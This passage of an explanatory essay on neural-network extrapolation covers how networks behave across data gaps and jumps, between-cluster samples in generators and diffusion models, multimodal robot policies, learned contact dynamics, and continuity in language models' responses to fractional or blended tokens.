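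The same networks were less confident on blurred noise whose pixel values had not been scaled up. Their average confidence ranged from 46% for the digit network to 83% for one of the photograph networks, compared with 99% and 95% respectively on real test pictures. Those averages are far too high for noise, but well short of certainty. The theorem describes what happens in the limit, and a picture with ordinary pixel values may be far from that limit.

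A radial basis function network behaves differently. It calculates its scores from bell-shaped bumps centred on the training examples. Every bump is close to zero far from all the examples, so the scores there are nearly equal and the network gives each class about the same probability. Hein and colleagues also prove this and give a formula for how far away an input must be.

### Other activation functions

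The outer pieces are straight because of the ReLU. With a different activation function, the nonlinear function inside each unit, the output continues differently. Sigmoid and tanh are S-shaped and level off on both sides. As the input moves away from the data, the hidden units reach their limits one after another, and the output becomes a sum of constants.

The output can level off at a different value from the one it had at the edge of the data. Rocha and colleagues trained a sigmoid network on x² between −3 and 3, where x² is 9 at both ends. The network's output levelled off near 20 on one side and 23 on the other, because some units were still changing at the edge and different units were active on each side. Once the output levels off, the error stays bounded only if the correct answer does too, so for x² the error grows without limit.

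A network's prediction can level off at the wrong value even when the correct answer also levels off. *A Critical Assessment of PINNs and Operator Learning for Geotechnical Engineering* (2025) describes three networks that were trained on how far loaded soil sank in its first two years and then predicted year 10. Soil of this kind sinks more and more slowly towards a final depth. All three networks matched the first two years to within about 3 millimetres. After that, the ReLU network continued in a straight line and predicted too much sinking. The tanh and sigmoid networks levelled off too early, at 60 to 61 millimetres, which was 39% too little. The training data did not show when the sinking would stop, so each network's prediction depended on its activation function.

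The GELU, a smooth relative of the ReLU common in language models, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a random value from a standard bell curve is below x. The result is nearly x for large positive inputs and nearly zero for large negative inputs. Looking at one unit alone can wrongly suggest that a GELU network grows without limit on one side of the data and levels off on the other.

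The output of a GELU network usually grows on both sides of the training data. Units with positive input weights grow to the right, and those with negative input weights grow to the left. Adding one of each gives xΦ(x) − xΦ(−x), which is close to |x| far from zero. Rocha and colleagues trained a GELU network with 64 hidden units on x². The trained network had 34 positive input weights and 30 negative ones, and its slope settled at 5.50 on the right and −5.93 on the left. At x = 200 it gave about 1,100, whereas the correct answer is 40,000. Of 15 such networks of various sizes, 14 grew on both sides. In the exception, every input weight ended up positive.

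From −6 to 6, however, the GELU network followed x² more closely than the ReLU and sigmoid networks did. A network's behavior in the limit is a poor guide to whether it will fit best slightly beyond the data.

Networks extrapolate well when their activation function resembles the target. Xu and colleagues found that tanh networks extrapolated tanh functions if the training range was wide enough, but did badly on other targets. Two-layer networks with the activation x² extrapolated quadratics, but four-layer ones failed because repeated squaring produces polynomials of up to the eighth degree.

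Even when an activation function has the right shape for the data, training can fail to find the right parameters. The "snake" activation, x + sin²(ax), was designed for repeating signals, but Belcak and Wattenhofer (2022), in *Periodic Extrapolative Generalisation in Neural Networks*, found that networks using it consistently failed to extrapolate them. Training often raised the frequency a and produced networks that used the snakes as almost straight segments to connect the training points. In one test, a single snake unit had to learn a signal generated by a snake with a = 1. The unit's a started between 0.7 and 1.3, but only a small minority of training runs reached 1. The others settled at nearby values where small changes no longer reduced the loss.

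All of this applies most directly to networks with few inputs and unbounded outputs. Rocha and colleagues limit their claim about endless growth to such networks, because the predictions of larger networks with layers that rescale their internal values often approach a constant instead.

### Why data inside the range cannot settle the continuation

*Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) argues that no training method can discover the correct continuation from the data alone, because infinitely many processes match within the training range and differ outside it.

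The functions x² and 4^(x − 1), for instance, are equal at x = 1 and x = 2 and never differ by more than 0.27 in between. At x = 10, the first is 100 and the second is 262,144.

The paper proves a limit on how reliably any method can tell two such candidates apart. Let ε be the typical difference between them within the training range (the root mean square), let σ be the standard deviation of the noise in each measurement, and let n be the number of examples. For at least one of the candidates, the method identifies it correctly with a probability of at most

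Φ(√n × ε / 2σ)

where Φ is the same bell-curve probability as in the GELU. For x² and 4^(x − 1), ε is about 0.19. With noise of 0.2, the limit is 68% for one example, 93% for ten, and practically 100% for a hundred. Enough data inside the range could therefore rule out this particular rival.

But some rivals match x² exactly inside the range. One equals x² up to x = 2, then continues smoothly along the straight line 4x − 4. Here ε is zero and the limit is 50%, so no method can do better than guessing at random, however many examples it has and however small the noise. Any other continuation of the curve beyond x = 2 gives another rival.

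Anything that favours one continuation over another must therefore come from outside the data, such as the activation function, the form of the input or someone's knowledge of the subject. Aguilar and colleagues trained a tanh network on sin x between −π and π. As a percentage of the typical size of the answer, its average error was 0.3% inside that range and 155.9% between π and 3π. They trained a second such network on a ninth-degree polynomial that differs from the sine by at most 0.007 inside the range but reaches about 796 at 3π, where the sine is zero. Outside the range, its error was 154.3% against the sine and 100.5% against the polynomial. Both networks levelled off in much the same way, and neither continued its own target correctly. A suitable change of coordinates almost eliminated the error on the sine, but whoever chose those coordinates already knew that the target repeats.

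The usual way to choose between models is cross-validation, which holds back some of the training data and picks the model that predicts it best. The held-back examples come from the same range as the rest, so they are little help in choosing between models that agree within that range. In 300 trials on the sine, cross-validation chose the repeating model 81.3% of the time and a polynomial otherwise. Testing the models on a narrow strip of data just outside the training range selected the repeating model every time.

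The strip can be narrow. If two candidates move apart at a rate of at least r beyond the edge, a strip of width √3 × ε/r is enough for their typical difference there to reach ε. For ε = 0.1 and r = 1, the width is about 0.17. But this approach requires some measurements beyond the original edge, and it can only choose among candidates that someone has proposed. Extending the range also only moves the edge outward, and infinitely many continuations remain beyond it.

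### What an assumption about smoothness can buy

The argument is much weaker if one can assume something about the target. Adcock and colleagues assume that it is holomorphic, a very strong form of smoothness. The values of a holomorphic function on any interval, however short, determine it wherever it can be extended while remaining holomorphic. The rival function that changes from x² to a straight line is not holomorphic, so the assumption excludes it.

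However, imperfect measurements may not be enough to find a function, even one that is determined in principle. The sine and its ninth-degree polynomial are both holomorphic and almost equal across the training range, but they are far apart at 3π. A tiny measurement error inside the range can therefore make a very large difference outside it, so such a function cannot be continued reliably without a further restriction, such as a limit on its size.

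With a restriction of this kind, Adcock and colleagues prove that a specially constructed family of tanh networks can extrapolate stably. The smoother the target is in a given input variable, the further the guarantee extends beyond the data in that variable. It holds for every test distribution inside the permitted region, even one that never produces a familiar input. For functions of a few variables, the error inside the training range can fall exponentially as examples accumulate, but stable extrapolation makes it fall much more slowly. With very many variables, most of which matter little, the error inside the range falls slowly anyway, and extrapolating over a moderate distance need not slow it further.

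The theorem applies to the network in that family with the lowest possible training error, which gradient descent may not find. The user must also decide whether the target is smooth enough. Assuming smoothness can be reasonable for many physical systems, where the governing equations are known to have smooth solutions, but training examples alone cannot confirm it.

### What training leaves behind at an unseen input

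Another approach is to ask how far training has changed the network's output for an unseen input. This depends on how well the input's gradient, which records how the output responds to a small change in each parameter, aligns with the gradients of the training examples. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* calls this gradient the input's tangent features.

In one experiment, a network was trained only on the handwritten digits 0 to 4. Before training, the tangent features of these digits were mixed together. After 200 passes through the data, they formed a separate cluster for each digit. The features of the digits 5 to 9, which the network had never seen, formed no distinct clusters. Even 7 had no cluster of its own, although a handwritten 7 can look much like a 1.

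The result is not very surprising, because training never required the network to distinguish a 5 from a 6. The clusters also come from a two-dimensional projection, which can be misleading.

Two further experiments compared the features directly, without flattening them, in networks trained on all ten handwritten digits. One was the printed-digit test mentioned earlier, in which the network did fairly well on every digit except 6, 7 and 9. The other tested a network on the letters M, N, U, V and A. The letters' tangent features had little in common with those of any digit, and no letter resembled one digit much more than the others. The network had therefore learned little from the digits that was specific to a given letter.

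Alignment depends only on the directions of the gradients, not their lengths, so the output can be large even when alignment is poor. In a ReLU network, the gradients generally get longer as the input moves away from the origin, because a change in a weight has more effect when it multiplies a larger number. Training examples that are barely relevant to a distant input can therefore still change the output there by a large amount, which is how the network can be almost certain about an input that has little in common with anything it learned.

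## What happens where the data have gaps or the correct answer jumps?

Training examples constrain a network's output on both sides of a gap, but on only one side beyond the edge of the data. If the correct answers on the two sides of the gap are similar, as in the water example with no readings between 40 °C and 60 °C, a gently sloping line between them is enough. If they differ, the output has to change somewhere inside the gap, where no example shows how it should change.

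### A gap sets a minimum slope

Suppose a network outputs 0 at one point and 1 at another point 0.2 away. The output changes by 1/0.2 = 5 times as much as the input, so the network's Lipschitz constant is at least 5. In general, if the outputs on two clusters of data differ by J and the clusters are a distance g apart, the network must have a slope of at least J/g somewhere. If the network fits labels of 0 and 1 across a gap of 0.001, that slope is at least 1,000.

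Along a straight line from one cluster to the other, a ReLU network's output is made up of straight pieces. The output rises by J over a distance g, so its average slope is J/g, and at least one piece must be at least that steep.

The argument gives a minimum but doesn't establish where the output climbs. The output could rise evenly across the whole gap, or stay near 0 for most of it and then rise in a much narrower strip. Either way, a continuous output passes through every value between 0 and 1. This does little harm in a classifier, where 0.5 marks the boundary between two classes. It matters more when the output is itself the answer and the only possible answers are 0 and 1.

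### Half the jump always remains

When the correct answer jumps, the gap has zero width, so no finite slope is steep enough to cross it. Take the density of water, which jumps from 917 to 1,000 kg/m³ at 0 °C, and let c be the network's output at exactly that temperature. Because the network is continuous, its output is also close to c a tiny distance to either side. Its error is therefore close to |c − 917| on the cold side and |1,000 − c| on the warm side. Those two numbers add up to at least 83, so one of them is at least 41.5. For a jump of size J, the worst error of any continuous network is at least J/2, however large the network is and however much data it is trained on.

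The average error, by contrast, can be tiny. The two-ReLU function for water is wrong only on its ramp, which is a tenth of a degree wide. Its error there averages about 21, so over a range of 100 degrees the average error is about 0.02. Making the ramp one-tenth as wide would cut the average error to a tenth, but the worst error would still be 41.5. Kratsios and Zamanlooy (2021) draw the same distinction in *Learning Sub-Patterns in Piecewise Continuous Functions* and use it to argue for networks with a built-in switch.

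Trained networks can do worse than a clean ramp. *Robust Deep FOSLS for Transmission Problems* (2026) describes networks that solve equations whose solution changes slope abruptly at an interface. A smooth network tended to overshoot near the break, partly because it slightly misplaced the break. The paper measures the overshoot by total variation, the sum of all rises and falls, which was 9.29 for a network with tanh units and 4.76 for one with squared ReLUs.

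### How well networks fit functions with jumps

When a function has only one input, jumps are a fairly minor problem on average. Liu, Cheng and Liao (2024), in *Deep Neural Networks are Adaptive to Function Regularity and Data Distribution*, trained ReLU networks on sine waves whose sections they had shifted up or down to create one, three, five or seven jumps. They varied the number of training examples and the noise, and repeated each setting 20 times. The average squared error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples, however many jumps the function had.

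You would expect this rate if the only difficulty were locating the jump. With n examples scattered at random between 0 and 1, the two examples on either side of a jump are typically about 2/n apart, and the network has to cross from one level to the other somewhere between them. If it crosses in the wrong place, its squared error is about J² over a strip about 1/n wide, which adds about J²/n to the average. With 256 examples and a jump of 2, the two neighbouring examples are about 0.008 apart, so fitting both requires a slope of about 250.

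More input variables make the problem harder because the answer now jumps across a surface. With n examples in d dimensions, neighbouring examples are roughly n^(−1/d) apart, so the uncertain strip along the surface is about that wide. With ten inputs and a million examples, the strip is about a quarter of the width of the input range. Liu and colleagues prove that, ignoring logarithms, the average squared error falls at least as fast as n^(−1/d) if the function is smooth enough away from its jumps. With ten inputs, halving this bound takes about 1,000 (2^10) times as many examples. They also cite an earlier result with a faster rate when the surface is smooth.

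### Generators and separate clusters

A generator is a network that turns random numbers into samples, such as pictures. The random numbers usually come from a bell curve, which has no gaps, but the data often have them. *Ensembles of Generative Adversarial Networks for Disconnected Data* (Luzi, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2020) gives the example of pictures of badgers and zebras, which form two separate clusters because no picture is halfway between the two animals.

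A continuous generator that produces both badgers and zebras must also produce outputs that are neither. If a random input that gives a badger is gradually changed into one that gives a zebra, the output also changes continuously, so it has to leave the badger cluster before it reaches the zebra cluster. Because the generator is continuous, all inputs close enough to one of these in-between inputs also give neither animal. They fill a region that has positive probability under the bell curve from which inputs are drawn. Luzi and colleagues prove this for any data that fall into separate closed clusters, whatever the training method. They think some data don't separate this way, because handwritten 1s and 7s overlap, as do successive frames of a video.

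The slope argument can be used to estimate the minimum share of samples that fall in the gap. Suppose a generator has one random input, drawn from a standard normal distribution, and produces two clusters of outputs equally often, 1 apart. If its slope never exceeds 10, the inputs that lead into the gap fill a strip at least 0.1 wide in the middle of the bell curve, so at least about 4% of all samples fall in the gap. With a maximum slope of 100, the minimum is about 0.4%.

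*Can Push-forward Generative Models Fit Multimodal Distributions?* (Salmona, Desolneux and colleagues, 2022) proves that the mismatch between generated and real data cannot fall below a minimum that depends on the generator's Lipschitz constant and the distance between clusters. Engineers often limit the Lipschitz constant to keep training stable, which makes it harder for the generator to keep the clusters apart.

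Experiments on generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated samples from real ones, are consistent with this. In *Disconnected Manifold Learning for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018), a single generator trained on separate line segments learned one connected shape that covered them all. *Learning disconnected manifolds* (2020) reports that GANs trained on separate clusters develop a zone in the input space where the output changes steeply, and inputs from that zone produce samples between the clusters. The obvious fixes are to use several generators or to draw the generator's inputs from a distribution that has gaps.

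### Why a diffusion model needs a steep function

Salmona and colleagues found in experiments that diffusion models, the main type of image generator, did not have this limit. During training, the computer adds varying amounts of random noise to real pictures, and the network learns to estimate that noise. To make a new picture, the model starts from pure noise and uses the network's estimates to remove a little of it in each of many steps. A likely reason diffusion models avoid the limit is that slopes multiply when one function feeds into the next, so fifty steps with a slope of 1.1 each give a total slope of about 117.

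But the network inside a diffusion model is still a continuous function, and separate clusters require it to be very steep. Suppose the real data have only two possible values, 0 and 1, equally common. Someone adds bell-curve noise with standard deviation s and shows you the result, x. The best estimate of the original value, in the sense of the lowest average squared error, is

1 / (1 + exp((1 − 2x) / 2s²))

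This curve rises from 0 to 1 around x = 0.5, where its slope is 1/(4s²). With s = 0.1 the slope is 25, and with s = 0.01 it is 2,500. As the sampler removes the last of the noise, the correct function approaches a jump.

Researchers usually describe the network in terms of the score, which gives the direction in which the noisy data become more common and how quickly they become so. Here the score is the best estimate minus x, divided by s². A sample just to either side of the midpoint should therefore move firmly away from it. If the learned score changes too gradually, a sample near the midpoint gets only a weak push and may still be there when the noise reaches zero.

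### Mode interpolation

In *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation*, Aithal, Maini and colleagues (2024) looked for such samples. A mode is a peak in the data distribution, here the centre of a cluster. They call generating samples between two modes, where real data never occur, "mode interpolation", and they call the samples "hallucinations".

Their simplest dataset consisted of numbers in three bell-shaped clusters, centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05. They trained a diffusion model on 50,000 of these numbers and used it to generate 100 million new ones. In a later test, they counted any number more than six standard deviations from every centre as false. On average, 100 million draws from the true distribution would contain 0.2 such numbers. The model produced numbers throughout the gaps between neighbouring clusters, more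 often close to the clusters.

False samples became rarer with more training data, more sampling steps and wider gaps between clusters. When the researchers moved the third cluster from 3 to 4, far fewer samples fell between 2 and 4 than between 1 and 2. A wider gap allows a gentler slope, so a smooth network can come closer to the correct function there.

Overall, few samples in such tests are false. *Score-Control for Hallucination Reduction in Diffusion Models* (Bhosale, Devulapally and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment with three clusters half a unit apart, in which about 0.005% of the samples were false. On a two-dimensional grid of 25 clusters, 1.2% were false.

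Aithal and colleagues also trained a model on 100,000 points arranged in a square grid of 25 clusters. The false samples lay along the lines between nearest neighbours. When the researchers rotated the grid into a diamond, these lines rotated with it. No false samples appeared between clusters that were level with each other, because those were no longer nearest neighbours. The errors were therefore concentrated in the narrowest gaps between clusters.

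To find the cause, they compared the learned score with the true one, which they could calculate exactly for these datasets. The true score had sharp jumps between clusters during roughly the last 20 of the 1,000 steps, but the network had learned a smoothed version. When they ran the same sampler with the true score in place of the network, they saw no false samples. This is the best evidence in the study because only the score differed between the two runs.

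### From numbers to pictures

The next dataset consisted of small black-and-white pictures with three columns. The left column could contain a triangle, the middle one a square and the right one a pentagon, each with probability one half. No training picture contained the same shape twice, but about 5% of the generated pictures did.

Aithal and colleagues argue that the interpolation happens in the network's internal activity, since a picture with two squares is not a pixel-by-pixel blend of two training pictures. When they flattened the activity of a middle layer to two dimensions, pictures with a square near the top formed one region, pictures with a square near the bottom formed another, and generated pictures with both squares lay in between. Flattening alone can create such an arrangement, as it did with Balestriero's cubes, so the explanation for these pictures is less certain than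 the one for numbers.

Mode interpolation is even less certain for hands. The researchers trained a model on 5,000 photographs of hands against a white background, and it generated some hands with missing fingers and others with six to eight. Hidden fingers cannot explain these errors, since the training photographs showed whole hands clearly. But nobody knows the true score for photographs of hands, so the researchers could not repeat the test that had worked for numbers. They infer mode interpolation from the resemblance between an extra finger and an extra square.

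### Detecting false samples

At every step, the sampler can use the network's output to compute an estimate of the finished picture. For ordinary samples, this estimate settles well before the end. For samples between clusters, it keeps changing, because the score is steep there, so a small move changes the estimate a lot. Aithal and colleagues therefore measured the estimate's variance over a window of steps and discarded samples for which it was high.

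| Data | False samples removed | Correct samples kept |
|---|---|---|
| Three clusters of numbers | 95% | 98% |
| Grid of 25 clusters | 96% | 95% |
| Shapes | 95% | 95% |
| Hands | 80% | 81% |

The right window was the last 15 steps for the numbers, the last 20 for the grid, and a much earlier stretch for the shapes. For hands, the researchers labelled 88 generated pictures as correct and 40 as false. At the rates in the table, about 71 correct pictures and 8 false ones would pass the filter, so about one in ten of the pictures that passed would still have the wrong number of fingers.

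The filter also helps when a model trains on an earlier model's output. On the grid, each new model learned from its predecessor's false samples and added its own, and by the twentieth generation the 25 clusters had almost merged into one. Filtering the samples between generations kept false samples rarer than discarding samples at random did.

Sobieski, Tivnan and colleagues (2026), in *Local Intrinsic Dimension Unveils Hallucinations in Diffusion Models*, retested the filter on 128 generated hands that human annotators had labelled. They compared it with a measure of how much the finished picture changes when the starting noise changes slightly. This measure did only slightly better than the filter. An estimate of the number of independent directions in which a picture can vary did clearly better than both. False hands had more such directions, as if the number of fingers were free to vary.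 They still call the root cause of such errors an open question.

### Is the smooth score the whole cause?

The choice of sampler also affects how many false samples appear. Aithal and colleagues used DDPM, which adds a little fresh noise at each step. DDIM, a popular faster sampler, adds none. In *Why DDIM Hallucinates More Than DDPM*, Ashiq, Arora and colleagues (2026) ran both samplers with the same trained network on a grid of 25 clusters, and DDIM produced many more false samples. DDIM usually skips steps, but the difference remained when it took more.

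They also prove that a sample can get stuck between clusters even with the exact score. Late in the process, a sample moves quickly to the line between its two nearest clusters and then along that line. Samples move away from the midpoint, but slowly when they are close to it. A sample's distance from the midpoint can grow at most exponentially, at some rate Λ, so getting from a distance a to a larger distance b takes at least ln(b/a)/Λ. A sample that starts close enough to the midpoint is therefore still near it when the process ends. In DDPM, the fresh noise added at each step soon moves such a sample to one side. Adding a few noisy steps at the end of DDIM lowered its rate of false samples.

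Ashiq and colleagues present this as a correction to the smoothing explanation, but I think the two explanations are compatible. As they note, the two samplers produce the same distribution if the score is exact and the steps are infinitely small. Hardly any samples from either sampler can then end up near the midpoint. Smaller steps did not remove the difference between the samplers in their experiments, so errors in the learned score probably still cause so many samples to end up there, and the noise helps to correct those errors.

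Bhosale and colleagues tested smoothing more directly. When they penalised large weights, or used fewer training examples, the learned score became smoother and false samples more common. They also prove that at a distance δ from a cluster, the density of generated samples is at least

C × exp(−Sδ − Lδ²/2)

where C is the lowest density at the edge of the cluster, S is the largest size of the score and L is its Lipschitz constant. At δ = 0.2, reducing L from 400 to 100 with the other terms fixed makes this minimum about 400 times higher. Because it is only a minimum, the formula shows that a smooth score forces some false samples, not that a steeper one prevents them.

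In practice, steeper scores did help. The researchers added a term to the training loss that rewards steepness. For pictures of four playing cards, the share with impossible cards fell from 22.4% to 2.3%. For chessboards, the share with illegal positions fell only from 71% to 56%. Too strong a reward made the results worse again. Chandran, Anumasa and Liu (2025), in *Laplacian Score Sharpening for Mitigating Hallucination in Diffusion Models*, instead sharpen the score during sampling, without retraining, and also report fewer false samples.

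Diffusion models need some smoothing, because a sampler that followed the exact score of a finite training set would only reproduce the training pictures. Chen (2025) argues in *On the Interpolation Effect of Score Smoothing in Diffusion Models* that these models can produce new pictures because smoothing makes them fill in the spaces between training examples. The new pictures are plausible when the space is within a cluster of examples but usually false when it is between clusters, although *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) points out that people sometimes want a combination of attributes that the training data lack. Nothing in the gap itself lets the network distinguish these cases.

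### Robots that learn from several correct actions

Suppose a robot learns by imitating demonstrations in which half of the demonstrators steer left around an obstacle (−1) and half steer right (+1). A network that predicts a single action p has an average squared error of ((p + 1)² + (p − 1)²)/2, or p² + 1. This error is lowest at p = 0, which sends the robot straight into the obstacle.

To avoid averaging, a policy, meaning the network that chooses actions, can take random numbers as an extra input and turn them into different actions. It is then a generator, and the slope argument applies. Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, prove a limit on how many separate actions such a policy can represent in a given situation. Let L be the Lipschitz constant of the map from random numbers to actions, let Δ be the smallest distance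 between two groups of correct actions, and count a group as represented if the policy chooses it with a probability above τ. The number of represented groups is at most

1 + [2(√(2π) × |Φ⁻¹(τ)| + 1) / (√(2π) × τ)] × L/Δ

with the second term rounded down. Φ⁻¹(τ) is the point on a standard bell curve below which a share τ of the values lie. For τ = 10%, the limit is 1 + 33.6 × L/Δ. A policy with L/Δ = 0.1 can represent at most four groups, and one with L/Δ below about 0.03 can represent only one.

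The reason is that only a limited number of groups fit under the bell curve from which the random inputs are drawn. Each group needs a region of inputs with a probability above τ, and regions for different groups must be at least Δ/L apart, or the output could not change enough between them. Random inputs that fall in the spaces between regions lead to incorrect actions.

Datres and colleagues tested this on four simulated navigation tasks, in which a policy saw one image and had to plan a whole route. A policy that predicted a single average route failed every time. A generative policy gave these results:

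| Task | Correct routes | Measured L/Δ | Estimated share of random inputs leading to invalid routes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 2 | 7.9 | negligible | 100% |
| Sequential | 4 | 17.7 | negligible | 99% |
| Radial | 16 | 2.63 | 46% | 47% |
| Corridor | 16 | 1.67 | 55% | 41% |

The steeper policies produced fewer invalid routes, as the argument predicts. But the two tasks with low success rates also had far more routes to learn, which may explain part of the difference. For τ = 1%, the theorem requires L/Δ to be at least 0.0275 to represent 16 routes, and the lowest measured value was about 60 times that. So a policy can easily satisfy the theorem and still have half of its attempts fall in the spaces between routes.

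On a real surgical robot that could grasp tissue in two ways, the averaging policy never succeeded. Another policy learned only one of the two ways and succeeded 85% of the time. A robot therefore doesn't need to learn every correct action, as long as it doesn't average them. Situations with several correct actions may also be less common than researchers assumed. In five standard simulated benchmarks, the estimated number of distinct actions per situation was between 1.0 and 1.23, and policies that predict a single action remained competitive.

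### Learning what happens on impact

When a falling object hits a hard floor, its velocity changes almost instantly. *Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) studied how this affects learning by varying the stiffness of a simulated floor. In the simplest test, a small weight fell towards a floor that acted like a damped spring, and networks learned to predict the weight's next velocity from noisy data. The natural timescale of such an impact is about 1/√k, where k is the stiffness per unit of mass, so it falls from 0.1 seconds at k = 100 to 0.02 seconds at k = 2,500.

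They trained 100 networks at each stiffness. On the stiffer floor, the networks' training error was 197% higher, their squared error against the true motion was 413% higher, and the variance between networks was 309% higher. The networks tended to fit a smooth curve through the abrupt change. Their predictions also differed more from one another there, as one would expect if few examples fall inside the steep part.

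A second experiment used a tumbling cube, with 10,000 simulated throws for training at each of three floor stiffnesses. The outcome is hard to predict even with perfect knowledge of the physics, because if the cube lands on a corner, a tiny difference in its position decides which way it falls. To separate this from the difficulty of learning, the researchers also gave the noisy measurements to the simulator that had produced the data. The simulator's predictions also got worse as stiffness increased, but the networks' training error rose nearly twice as fast. For long-term predictions on the stiffest floor, the networks used data about 100 times less efficiently. Even that floor was soft enough for the 10-centimetre cube to sink 12 millimetres into it.

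Part of the problem is how training measures error. Suppose a network predicts the right change in velocity at an impact, but a hundredth of a second too late. It has described the impact almost correctly, but for that hundredth of a second, its predicted velocity is wrong by the full size of the jump. *Generalization Bounded Implicit Learning of Nearly Discontinuous Functions* (2021) shows that losses based on prediction error typically give weak guarantees for such functions. It proposes a loss that instead measures how far a prediction violates the conditions that define the correct answer. This loss is less sensitive to steep slopes.

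Engineers often avoid having a network learn the jump. *Contact-Aware Neural Dynamics* (2026) uses a network to predict only whether a robot's fingers are touching an object, because the force itself spikes on contact. NeRD, a learned simulator of robot motion, uses conventional geometry to detect collisions and a network for the rest of the dynamics. *FlashNeRD* (Ataei, Nabian and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that is up to 55 times faster than NeRD and more accurate over long simulations.

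Other results suggest that the type of network matters. Parmar and colleagues used general-purpose networks that received the cube's state as a list of numbers. Graph networks instead represent a scene as linked parts and compute how the parts affect each other. *Learning Differentiable Tensegrity Dynamics using Graph Neural Networks* (2024) cites several studies in which graph networks learned rigid contact, contrary to earlier claims that neural networks could not. According to *Scaling Face Interaction Graph Networks to Real World Scenes* (2024), simulators built on graph networks can predict real collisions more accurately than a conventional simulator fitted to the same objects, even with fairly few recorded examples.

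## Do language models treat discrete text as continuous?

Text is discrete, so a tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens for a language model, can produce "apples" or "bananas" but nothing halfway between them. OpenAI's *gpt-oss* documentation describes a tokenizer with 201,088 tokens. The model looks up an embedding for each token, usually a vector of several hundred to several thousand numbers, and all later computation is ordinary neural-network arithmetic.

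After training, a model with that tokenizer can receive only 201,088 different vectors from text. The embeddings shift slightly at every training step, so the model also receives other vectors during training, but ordinary training never gives it a mixture of two tokens. Almost the whole embedding space is therefore a gap in the data. The network still computes an output at every point in that gap, and because its layers are continuous functions, the output changes continuously along any path from one token to another. Continuity doesn't determine whether the outputs in between make sense or how abruptly they change.

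### Half a token

A transformer combines information from different positions by a process called attention. At each position, it gives every token up to that point a weight w, then takes the weighted average of vectors v that it computes from those tokens. Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, extend this average to tokens that last for only a fraction of a step. They give each token a duration d, which is 1 for ordinary text, and compute

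(d₁w₁v₁ + d₂w₂v₂ + …) / (d₁w₁ + d₂w₂ + …)

They also move the later tokens closer, so that a half-length token takes up half a position. The model's trained parameters stay the same.

In one example, Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, had to count the fruits in the sentence "apple apple apple apple". With the words at full duration, it answered 4. As the researchers shortened all four words together, the most likely answer went from 4 to 3, then 2, then 1, and the probabilities shifted gradually between them.

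They then ran 200 counting tasks of this kind on six open models, shrinking the durations from 1 to 0.1 and recording how many different numbers became the model's top answer. If a model treated tokens as indivisible, each task would give one number. The average was 2.9, which the paper reports as 190% more distinct answers than a discrete reading predicts. Averages for individual models ranged from 1.85 for Mistral 7B to 3.6 for Llama 2 13B. They excluded about a fifth of the tasks because the tokenizer split the repeated word into several tokens.

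Part of this result follows from the formula. Four identical tokens of duration 0.5 contribute as much to the average as two full tokens, ignoring positions, so an answer of 2 is unsurprising. Durations such as 0.6 are more informative, because four tokens then correspond to 2.4 apples, which no text can produce. The model could have given nonsense, but it divided its probability between sensible numbers.

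The effect also appears with whole sentences and arithmetic. When the researchers shortened the sentences in a list of Alice's purchases, Llama 3 answered as if she had bought fewer items. When they shortened "13" in "The sum of 24 and 13 is", Llama 2's answer began with 2 instead of 3, as if the second number had a single digit.

In a larger test of such sums, 79% of the usable cases followed this pattern, but only 26% did for Llama 3. Llama 3 probably differs because it encodes a two-digit number as one token. Shortening two separate digit tokens makes them resemble one token, but a shortened single token resembles nothing in ordinary text.

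### Between apples and bananas

Marro and colleagues also replaced a word with a weighted average of two embeddings. As they shifted the weight from "apples" to "bananas", Llama 3's answer to whether the thing was red changed smoothly from yes to no, while its answer to whether it was a fruit stayed yes. Its answer for the thing's most common colour went from red to green to yellow. Several other models did the same.

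The researchers think this shows that the model knows of a fruit between apples and bananas, but a simpler explanation may be that it blends its answers for the two. Suppose a model gives red 50% and green 40% for apples, and yellow 50% and green 40% for bananas. An equal blend gives green 40%, red 25% and yellow 25%, so green would be the most likely answer even if the model had no concept of an intermediate fruit.

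A broader test partly rules out blending as the explanation. The researchers took 50 pairs of objects, asked four yes-or-no questions about each pair, and moved between the two objects' embeddings in 40 steps. Blending two answers cannot produce a probability higher than both or lower than both. In 21% of the usable cases, the probability of "yes" or "no" went at least 5 percentage points above or below both of its endpoint values. Something other than blending happened in those cases, though not in most.

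The output also changed unevenly along the path. Marro and colleagues divided the output's steepest slope by its total range, so a steady change would score 1. The average score was 6.2, and averages for individual models ranged from about 5 to 9. They call this measure imperfect, and it can exaggerate small fluctuations when the output is almost the same at both ends of the path.

### How much a few tokens can change

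These experiments use inputs that no user can type. For real text, a small change means replacing a few tokens out of many. Pasten, Jimenez and colleagues (2025), in *Continuity and Isolation Lead to Doubts or Dilemmas in Large Language Models*, prove a form of continuity for this kind of change. For every ε above zero there is a δ above zero such that, if two prompts of equal length end in the same token and differ in at most a share δ of their tokens, each next-token probability differs between them by at most ε. The value of δ depends on the model and ε, but not on the prompts' length.

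The theorem covers transformers in which each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, as in most language models. It also requires a compact positional encoding, which means that the numbers representing each token's position must stay within fixed limits however long the text becomes. The two most common kinds, sinusoidal and rotary encodings, meet this condition, but an encoding that uses the position itself (1, 2, 3 and so on) does not.

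Fixed limits matter because they also bound the attention weights. Suppose the largest possible weight is 10 times the smallest. If 1% of the tokens change, they hold at most about 9% of the total weight, even if each has the largest weight and all the others have the smallest. In a long enough prompt, a single token's share becomes negligible.

The proof must account for the earliest positions, which have little to average over. Changing the first token can strongly affect the next few positions, but these make up a small share of a long prompt, and later positions average over them too.

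The limit can be extremely weak. Attention weights are exponentials of scores, so a difference of about 7 between two scores makes one weight 1,000 times the other. If 1% of the tokens have the larger weight, they can hold 91% of the total. Their share stays below 1% only if they make up no more than about one token in 100,000, so in any shorter prompt a single replacement exceeds 1%.

The theorem doesn't apply to some designs, such as one that multiplies the attention scores by the logarithm of the prompt's length. The ratio between the largest and smallest weights then grows with the length, so one token can keep a large share of the weight however long the prompt is. When Pasten and colleagues put this kind of attention into existing models, they became much more sensitive to small changes.

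### A learned sequence captures its neighbours
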